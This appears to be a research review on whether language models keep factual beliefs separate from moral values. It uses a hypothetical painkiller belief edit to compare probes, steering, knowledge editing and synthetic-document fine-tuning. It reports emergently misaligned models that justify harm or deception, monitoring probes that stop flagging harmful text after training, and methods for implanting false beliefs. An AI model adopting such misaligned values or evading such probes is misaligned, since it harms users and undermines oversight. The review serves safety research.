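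The results for attention heads were similar. In each model, Liga and colleagues picked ten heads that strongly affected moral answers, then tested them on new pairs. The heads' share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs as for the other norms (a ratio of 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without). Replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on the others.

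The models still represent which standard applies. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information went beyond topic. The team wrote 23 pairs of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time.

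Pushing along the category direction made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it also lowered approval of every kind of phrase. In eight smaller models, the team instead removed a direction associated with moral words. This weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11%, and in seven of the eight models it weakened other preferences less or not at all. A probe can tell moral from non-moral norms almost perfectly, even though pushing a model to approve of one also raises its approval of the other.

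Sentiment overlaps with this approval mechanism too. Liga and colleagues tested phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is being judged, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these phrases as on the non-moral norms.

Part of the overlap may lie in how models produce evaluative words, since "good" can describe a raffle win as well as a rescue. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead, only six or seven of the 14 showed a larger drop in preference from removing the heads than from removing any of the random sets of ten tested. The pairs about evidence contrast careful with careless reasoning, such as verifying a surprising statistic or trusting it, and the published cosine pools them with pairs about etiquette, prudence and aesthetics, so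 we can't draw conclusions about truth from them either.

### Six moral topics and a mean cosine near 0.22

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for finer divisions within morality. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these, the study trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones in OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The probes detect a moral topic but don't separate good acts from bad ones, so they are closer to the category direction than to the approval direction.

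In the version with about a billion parameters, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.22 at the first layer, but the directions there were unstable when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs per topic. In the later layers, where nearly all the directions were stable, the average was 0.23 to 0.27. Sampling noise lowers even these values, so the true cosines are probably somewhat higher.

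Six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged 0.013 under the same procedure. The moral topics therefore share something that an arbitrary collection of concepts doesn't. This could be morality or emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Testing emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners would separate these explanations. Reblitz-Richardson describes this control but did not run it.

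The choice of baseline strongly affected the results. When the six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences instead of each having a matched set, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral topics. Kuli's emotion experiment had the same problem with its neutral speech. The method of finding the directions also mattered. At the first layer, differences of means gave 0.41 and the probes gave 0.22.

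### Truth against sentiment

The most direct comparison of truth with sentiment comes from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, who concluded that "what is good" and "what is true" share one axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which the activations at the last token varied most. This "judgment axis" correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. They then built two more axes in the same way:

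- a valence axis, from asking whether words such as "gain" and "loss" are positive or negative
- a truth axis, from asking whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'" are right or wrong

Scores on the judgment axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on the valence axis and at 0.995 with scores on the truth axis. The axes themselves were much less alike. Lu and colleagues correlated their entries, which in thousands of dimensions is nearly the same as taking the raw cosine, and got 0.56 and 0.64. The gap appeared in all eight models they tested:

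| Compared with the judgment axis | Correlation of scores | Similarity of axes |
|---|---|---|
| Valence axis | 0.86–0.99 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Truth axis | 0.74–1.00 | 0.38–0.80 |

The score correlations overstate how similar the axes are. The truth axis is by definition the direction of greatest variance in the alphabet task, so it strongly affects the scores along any direction that overlaps with it. If the variance along the truth axis were 50 times that along every direction perpendicular to it, an axis with a cosine of 0.64 to it would have a score correlation of 0.99, and even one with a cosine of 0.2 would reach 0.82. The raw similarities are a better guide, and they are still far above chance.

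It is less clear that the "truth axis" measures truth. The activations at the last token reflect the model's answer, because it is about to write "right" or "wrong". Gemma-2-9B judged alphabetical order with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. Scores on the axis predicted the model's own answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but predicted the correct answers at only 0.706. In the largest model (72 billion parameters), the correct answers were slightly easier to predict. Lu and colleagues accordingly call the shared direction a "valence-assent axis". A model can assent to a falsehood, so assent is not the same as truth.

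*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent truth separately from what people of a given era believed. A probe that distinguished statements believed in an era from statements that were false for that era was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe. This is only a raw cosine, so the two probes' scores could still be closely related.

Lu and colleagues found that pushing along the judgment axis changed how positive the model rated news headlines, both on a scale from 0 to 9 and in a two-way choice. It also shifted choices between pleasant and unpleasant words, but not between "apple" and "banana". So support and pleasantness seem to overlap in these models.

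The same push changed answers to factual yes/no questions. When pushed one way, the model answered "no" to a question about toads and frogs and listed their differences as the reason. When pushed the other way, it answered "yes" and cited their classification. In a task about alphabetical order, it gave the false reason that "i" comes before "h" to support a wrong answer. A push towards saying "yes" could produce all of this without changing what the model represents as true before it answers. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis should have little effect on questions such as "3 + 8 = ?", where there is nothing to endorse or reject. This would be worth testing, because an edit that changed the model's beliefs about arithmetic should change its answer.

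A single axis also leaves out most of what a model represents about sentiment. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that removing a valence axis from Qwen3-4B's activations lowered the AUROC of a retrained sentiment probe only from 0.909 to 0.907. Tigges and colleagues found a much larger effect from ablating one direction, but they measured the model's own classifications and didn't train a new probe on the remaining activations. A truth direction perpendicular to one sentiment direction may therefore still overlap with others.

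### Ethical statements and factual truth

The truthfulness-spectrum study included ethical statements among its kinds of truth, which makes it look like a test of truth against moral value. Its labels show that it tests something else. Ying and colleagues took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, and had the assistant respond to each with "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The probes read the activations over that response, and the label was whether the verdict was correct:

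| | "This is wrong." | "This is not wrong." |
|---|---|---|
| Good act | False | True |
| Bad act | True | False |

If the four combinations of act and verdict are about equally common, knowing whether the act is good doesn't help predict the label, so a probe that detected only moral value would have an AUROC of 0.5. The ethical probe has to detect whether the verdict fits the act, which is a kind of truth about moral questions.

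Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ethical verdicts transferred well to factual, definitional, logical and fictional truth, and vice versa. But erasing either factual or ethical truth with LEACE left the other fully readable, so each has some directions of its own.

The transfer could occur because the model has a common signal for "this is right" that covers both correct facts and correct moral verdicts. It could also occur because the two sets of statements share a cue that has little to do with truth.

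The word "not" alone can't explain good transfer, although the researchers produced some of their false factual statements by inserting it. A probe that had learned "not means false" would label every "This is not wrong" as false, which is correct for bad acts and incorrect for good ones, so it would score 0.5 on balanced examples. The choice of layer also makes this explanation less likely. Poulis and colleagues found that negation dominates the truth signal only in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of 80, roughly equivalent to layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model, which is close to where the general truth direction starts to dominate.

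Expectedness is a more serious candidate, because "This is wrong" is a likely continuation after a description of cruelty, just as "France" is likely after "Paris is the capital of". Crossing good and bad acts with the two verdicts doesn't remove this cue, because the cue depends on whether the verdict matches the act. Ordinary truth probes also score near chance on expectation-inverted lying, which suggests that they respond partly to what fits the conversation.

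Better prompts could separate these explanations. Jayabahu recommends breaking the link between the answer and the symbol that expresses it. For example, "K" could mean "wrong" in half the prompts and "not wrong" in the other half. This would rule out the wording of the verdict as an explanation, but not expectedness, because the correct symbol would still be more likely. Researchers could test expectedness by asking the model to speak as someone with reversed morals, so that the false verdict becomes the expected one. Ying and colleagues built a set of prompts that make the false answer the expected one for factual statements, but not for moral ones.

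Even if a shared signal for "right" is the explanation, that would not answer the developers' question. A model could still use one direction for the correctness of both factual claims and moral verdicts, and a separate direction for whether an act is kind or cruel.

### The missing experiment

The studies that come closest to the developers' question each tested a different pair:

| Pair | Source | Main tests |
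|---|---|---|
| Moral value and grammar or price | Cho and colleagues | Correlation of scores on crossed sentences; reversing one direction and reading the other concept in the answers |
| Moral approval and approval by other norms | Liga and colleagues | Raw cosine; pushing one direction and reading both kinds of approval |
| Six moral topics | Reblitz-Richardson | Raw cosine |
| Support, pleasantness and assent to facts | Lu and colleagues | Similarity of axes; correlation of scores; pushing the judgment axis |
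| Factual truth and correct moral verdicts | Ying and colleagues | Probe transfer; covariance-weighted cosine; erasure |

None of these studies used the causal inner product, and none steered along a truth direction and then measured moral value. Ying and colleagues steered along truth directions but scored only answers to factual questions. Mueller and colleagues used sentences that crossed four concepts, including sentiment but not truth.

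Nor does anyone appear to have crossed the truth of factual statements with how pleasant their content is, although the sentences are easy to write:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| True | Vaccination eradicated smallpox. | Traders shipped enslaved Africans to Brazil. |
| False | Vaccination eradicated malaria. | Traders shipped enslaved Africans to Antarctica. |

A few thousand sentences like these would be enough to estimate directions for truth and pleasantness, measure the angle between them, test whether each probe picks up the other concept, and shift the model's activations along each direction while measuring both concepts. Testing moral value would also require separating wrongdoing from unpleasantness, since slavery involves both. An earthquake that kills thousands is terrible, but nobody has done wrong, and a thief may enjoy a wonderful holiday on stolen money. With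 true and false reports of events like these, researchers could test whether a shift along the truth direction changes how the model represents wrongdoing or only how it represents unpleasantness.

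## Which kind of separability a belief edit needs

The developers want their model to believe that the painkiller damages the liver. If the edit works, the model should stop recommending the drug for an ordinary headache, which is a proper consequence of the new belief. It should still consider liver damage exactly as bad as before, and any change in that judgment would be leakage.

A belief edit should leave the model's evaluations unchanged when the prompt states the relevant facts. If the prompt gives the drug's risk of liver damage as 20%, the model doesn't need its own belief about the drug, so a systematic change in its answer after the edit probably comes from how it weighs the outcomes. This is a better test than requiring zero off-target effect, which would count the changed recommendation as a fault. Requiring zero effect would also pass a shallow edit, where the model repeats the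 new fact but still recommends the drug.

### Beliefs and values in one formula

Decision theorists write the expected value of an action a as

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) V(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if someone takes the action, and V(o) is how good the outcome is. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, calls these the descriptive and evaluative dimensions. A belief edit may change P(o | a), and EV(a) may change as a result, but V(o) may not.

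Suppose the model values pain relief without side effects at 10, liver damage at −90 and no treatment at 0. If the risk of liver damage is p, then

EV(prescribe) = 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

Before the edit, the model estimates the risk at 1%, so prescribing the drug has a value of 9 and the model recommends it. After the edit, the model estimates the risk at 20%, so the value falls to −10 and the model recommends against it.

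The recommendation changes sign at a risk of 10%. This threshold depends only on the values, so it shows whether they have moved. It also stays the same if we multiply every value by the same positive number, which is useful because the scale of V is arbitrary. Here are four ways the edit could turn out:

| | Before | Clean edit | Harm matters less | Harm matters more | Belief doesn't spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
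| Value of liver damage | −90 | −90 | −30 | −190 | −90 |
| Risk the model reports | 1% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Recommends the drug, risk not stated | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest stated risk it accepts | 10% | 10% | 25% | 5% | 10% |

If the model starts giving harm more weight, it makes the right recommendation, and only the threshold shows that its values have changed. If it gives harm less weight, it still recommends the drug, which is also what it would do if the new belief had failed to spread.

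*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as α times the difference in their expected utilities, where α measures how consistently the chooser follows expected utility. Choices alone reveal little about beliefs and utilities separately, because the two affect choices only through their product, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Options with stated probabilities depend only on utilities, but replacing some choices with such options narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1% in Helzner's simulations. The developers therefore need to choose the stated risks carefully, and the most informative ones lie near the threshold where a small change in values reverses the answer.

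The parameter α is also useful because an edit that damages the model in general would make its answers more random without necessarily moving the threshold. In a plot of how often the model recommends the drug against the stated risk, the midpoint of the curve reflects the model's values and the steepness reflects its consistency.

The requirement doesn't depend on expected value, so it also applies to moral views that don't fit this formula, such as a rule against deceiving patients whatever the outcome. A change in the facts about a painkiller gives a model no reason to drop that rule when the prompt states everything relevant.

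### Is each kind of separability necessary or sufficient?

The intervention test appears twice in this table, because it matters a great deal where the researcher reads the result.

| Kind of separability | Necessary for values to stay fixed? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide angle between the directions | No | No |
| Free combination in the output | Partly | No |
| Truth probe at chance on moral value | No | No |
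| Pushing the belief leaves a value probe's score unchanged | No | No |
| The edit leaves answers unchanged when the prompt states the facts | Yes | Yes, if the prompts cover every relevant case |

The small worked example rules out the angle between writing directions as the test of whether a belief edit will have side effects. A push on truth had no side effect in Case 1, even though the writing directions overlapped, while the next layer could still produce one in Case 3, where the directions were perpendicular.

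Free combination is partly necessary because the new belief and the old values have to be able to occur together. No edit can make a model disbelieve "Cruelty is wrong" without changing how it values cruelty. The painkiller example clearly meets the requirement, since a model can consider a drug dangerous and liver damage bad. But a combination can be possible without a particular edit producing it. The recommendation also shouldn't vary freely with the belief. If a model with fixed values could combine any belief about the risk with any recommendation, it would not be using the belief at all.

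A belief edit can avoid side effects even if the truth probe predicts moral value better than chance, because the probe may do so only because of which statements the researcher collected. But chance performance doesn't rule out side effects. The truth probe in Case 3 was at chance, and the side effect came later.

Case 3 also shows why an unchanged score on the value probe is not enough to establish that the values are unchanged. If the score does change, the answers may still stay the same, because later layers may not use the change or may cancel it. The developers need a change in belief to leave the values unchanged, but it doesn't matter to them whether a change in values would shift beliefs. A symmetric measure such as cosine can't capture this one-way requirement.

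Pushing along a general truth direction across the whole text could also make "Harming patients is acceptable" seem truer, along with the claim about the drug. This risk is realistic because Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth and probes for correct moral verdicts transfer to each other. The developers should change only the one belief, either by pushing only at the words about the drug or by editing the weights.

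Measuring the model's answers captures the effects of all the later layers and doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates or probe. The answers are also what patients and doctors will read. The drawbacks are cost and coverage, since a finite set of prompts can miss a change in values that appears only in unusual situations.

### Training can move the directions

Developers who want a lasting change usually edit the model's weights. A probe they fitted before the edit may then give wrong readings.

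How far the directions move depends on the training. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), 200 steps of reinforcement learning moved the plotted concept directions by a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033, or about 11 to 15 degrees. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when probes were part of the training and the researchers kept refitting them, the probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. A probe that the researchers left unchanged stopped flagging harmful text because its scores fell for both harmful and harmless text, which put the harmful text on the harmless side of its boundary. The two kinds of text were still separable.

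Refitting the probe solves this problem but can hide a change in degree. If the edit makes the model treat every harm as half as bad, a new probe trained on the same good and bad examples could still classify them all correctly. Its accuracy measures whether the model distinguishes good from bad, but the developers also need to know how bad the model considers harm to be.

The developers could instead correct for how the activations moved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between the two versions' activations on the same texts. The map needed no labels and restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases tested. The developers should fit such a map on texts unrelated to harm, because a map fitted on moral texts could also correct for the change they are looking for.

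### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change a fact by adding a calculated update to the feed-forward weights. If a weight matrix W receives the vector k when the model processes a subject, the edited matrix W + Δ gives a new output for that k. AlphaEdit adds a safeguard by choosing Δ so that

Δk = 0

for the vectors that belong to knowledge the researcher wants to keep. The layer then gives the same output for those vectors as before. This is close in spirit to requiring w_B · v_A = 0, and it has a similar limit, because it guarantees nothing about vectors outside the protected set. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that researchers estimate the protected space from a finite sample, so the protection is approximate and the leakage builds up over successive edits.

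The most relevant evidence on values comes from Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues' *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama3-8B, one after another, and compared the model's free-form answers before and after. For each group of related prompts, one language model read about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a description of the difference. A second model used that description to tell edited from unedited answers on new prompts.

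On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed this test on prompts about personality and values, and 37 of 50 passed on prompts about people and social groups. The edited model's answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which matches the content of some edits (one concerned Tirana). The model also justified harm or deception more readily. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality questions showed almost no change.

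The method doesn't seem prone to false positives, because it found no differences on the same 135 groups when Pope and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. But the differences after editing were modest, with an average AUROC of 0.63 on the personality prompts. The ethical drift is also only one theme in a summary that another language model wrote, and nobody tested that theme separately. Without a control edit, we can't tell whether the new facts caused the drift or ROME simply damaged the model.

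Tests of general ability are a poor way to detect a belief edit's side effects. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) deliberately edited models' ethical behaviour and found broader effects on moral accuracy, while scores for general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

Knowledge editing can also fail by changing too little. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then gave the model tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but failed to make the model use it in these tasks. A painkiller edit that failed this way would leave the recommendation unchanged.

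### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues had more success with synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a claim as true, then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The trained models applied most implanted facts in practical tasks and defended them in debate, though facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile.

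When Slocum and colleagues put the same facts in a prompt instead, the models used them but often abandoned them under pressure. In the facts-stated test, a model may likewise not fully accept a stated risk that contradicts what it has learned about a drug. Using an invented drug name avoids this conflict.

They did not test whether the training changed the models' values. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, did test other factual beliefs, using truth probes on two small Llama models. For each implanted claim, the author had a language model generate 20 statements that should become more likely if the claim were true, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated ones, and then checked them by hand. These are the average changes in probability for the 8-billion-parameter model:

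| Implanted claim | The claim itself | Related beliefs | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tips for baking cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Only the claim about arithmetic clearly spread as it should. Unrelated beliefs stayed mostly stable in this model but shifted in the 3-billion-parameter one.

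Training on false facts also narrowed the gap between the model's average probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Refitting the probe did not remove this effect. The post attributes the effect to the falsehoods, because training on neutral or truthful conversations left the gap at 0.88 or 0.89. However, training on mathematics reduced the gap to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may explain much of the change.

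*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to testing values. Models were trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on practical tasks. That is mildly reassuring, though a change of sentiment about overdiagnosis could be a reasonable response to new facts or a change in values. Questions that stated the facts would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

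Researchers can deliberately change a model's values by training it on documents. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* used this method to make models more compassionate towards animals, and the effect extended to humans. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave. Two models could then learn different values from identical later training, depending on which documents they had been trained on. So the developers can't assume that a document written like a factual report will affect only a model's beliefs.

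### Accurate facts in a slanted voice

Accurate training data can change a model's opinions on subjects the data never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers in dry academic prose, all factually defensible but leaning right or left (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*). The models' views on criminal justice, the environment and other topics shifted in the same political direction as the answers.

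New beliefs about economics might justify some of those shifts, but they can't justify why the right-leaning models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt produced political shifts in the same direction, but they were usually smaller.

Graham and colleagues also trained two models on the same accurate food safety advice, one on a plain version and the other on a version in the voice of a wellness magazine. On health questions, the plain version lowered a score for credulity by 0.06 and the wellness version raised it by 0.49. The grader may have been scoring the wellness tone itself, because the gap between the two versions was almost as large on the control questions (0.54) as on health questions (0.55). A separate test gives more convincing evidence that tone alone can change what a model accepts. When users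 expressed dangerous delusions, the wellness model scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original model.

For the painkiller, the safest documents would report the trial results plainly and vary in style. Thousands of indignant articles about a reckless drug company could teach the model indignation along with the risk of liver damage.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest cases of values changing by accident come from *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning produces misbehaviour far outside the training topic. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to 6,000 generated questions in each of several domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on each domain produced broad misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found the same in OLMo 3 7B. The original model gave aligned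 responses more than 95% of the time, but after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned ones more than 40% of the time. Misalignment also appeared in its answers to questions about its worldview, although at a lower rate than for questions about safety.

Training a model on false answers to trivia can be enough to make it choose harmful options when asked about its intentions. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained this way scored 0.92 for choosing such options, compared with 0.19 for models trained on insecure code.

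The expected-value formula suggests one reason bad advice is so risky as training data. Suppose the training examples recommend a drug that damages the liver in 20% of patients. With the values from the worked example, that advice makes sense if the model assigns liver damage a probability below 10%, or if it assigns the correct probability but a value above −40. Training on the advice rewards either change. A trial report bears only on the probability, at least if its tone is neutral.

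A control from the original research fits this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that training on insecure code caused much less misalignment when the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so that it no longer implied bad intent. The developers should therefore prefer documents about the trials to example conversations in which the assistant gives advice.

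The same study found a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%. So protecting a direction during training can work, depending on where the protection is applied.

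Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found less agreement between directions from different kinds of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Removing a direction that carries bad values in one fine-tuned model can therefore make another model more misaligned.

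The percentages are not robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could reverse the misalignment almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one, and measures coherence and capability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour, so that general damage to the model isn't mistaken for misalignment. The painkiller edit is also milder than any of these cases, because its content is true. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change values by accident, but we can't use it to estimate how much the painkiller edit would change them.

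### Geometry as a first screen

Geometric tests are much cheaper than a full test of the answers, since a dot product between two known vectors costs almost nothing.

The geometry of a model's activations before fine-tuning can also show which prompts to check afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the best layer, so predictions for single prompts would be weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

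The developers could use such distances to decide which moral questions to test most heavily. They could also drop a steering direction early if it has a large dot product with a well-tested reader for moral value. But they should still run the later tests on an edit when the dot product is small, because similarity measures predicted side effects poorly in Ong and colleagues' experiments.

### A step-by-step test

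The following procedure would test the painkiller edit, and it would work for other belief edits with different questions.

1. **Write crossed items.** Combine several levels of risk with several outcomes, from a dry mouth to liver failure, and with two drug names, the real one and an invented one. Ask each question once with the risk stated and once without. (The invented drug only needs the stated version.) Add questions about unrelated facts and values, such as honesty and fairness.

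2. **Measure beliefs separately.** Ask for the probability of liver damage without mentioning any decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does this in a fresh context five times and averages the answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), one such answer captured over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses, but only in the best models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a check on weaker ones. If a model acts on the probability it reports, then its actions should contain no further information about what actually happens.

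3. **Fix the tolerance before editing.** For example, the developers might require the 10% threshold to stay between 8 and 12.5%. The whole confidence interval has to lie within the tolerance, because a small test can easily find "no significant difference" when the values have moved. To limit a change in the rate of recommendations to 3 percentage points, they would need about 2,100 independent answers before the edit and the same number after, even if the observed change were zero.

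4. **Take the first measurements.** Record the answers, some longer free-form responses and the probe scores. Run the unedited model twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

5. **Make control edits as well as the real one.** Use the same method and the same amount of text to teach the model a neutral fact, such as the colour of the tablet. A second control could report that the drug is even safer than doctors had thought. If all the edits move the values in the same way, the method is probably to blame. A third control could report the real trial results in a different tone.

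6. **Repeat the measurements.** Read the activations with the old probes, the refitted probes and the old probes after realignment. Have someone compare the free-form responses without knowing which model wrote them, since Pope and colleagues found changes that the yes/no questions missed.

7. **Compare the results with the four possible outcomes.** The reported risk should have risen, and the model should now advise against the drug when nobody states the risk. The highest stated risk it accepts should be the same as before. If that threshold has moved for the invented drug too, the values have probably leaked. If it has moved only for the real drug, the model is probably still using its own belief about the drug instead of the stated risk.

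The developers should repeat the test after any later training, because that training could undo the edit and lead the model to recommend the painkiller again. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), AlphaEdit's success rate on 1,000 edits to Llama2 fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning on unrelated data.
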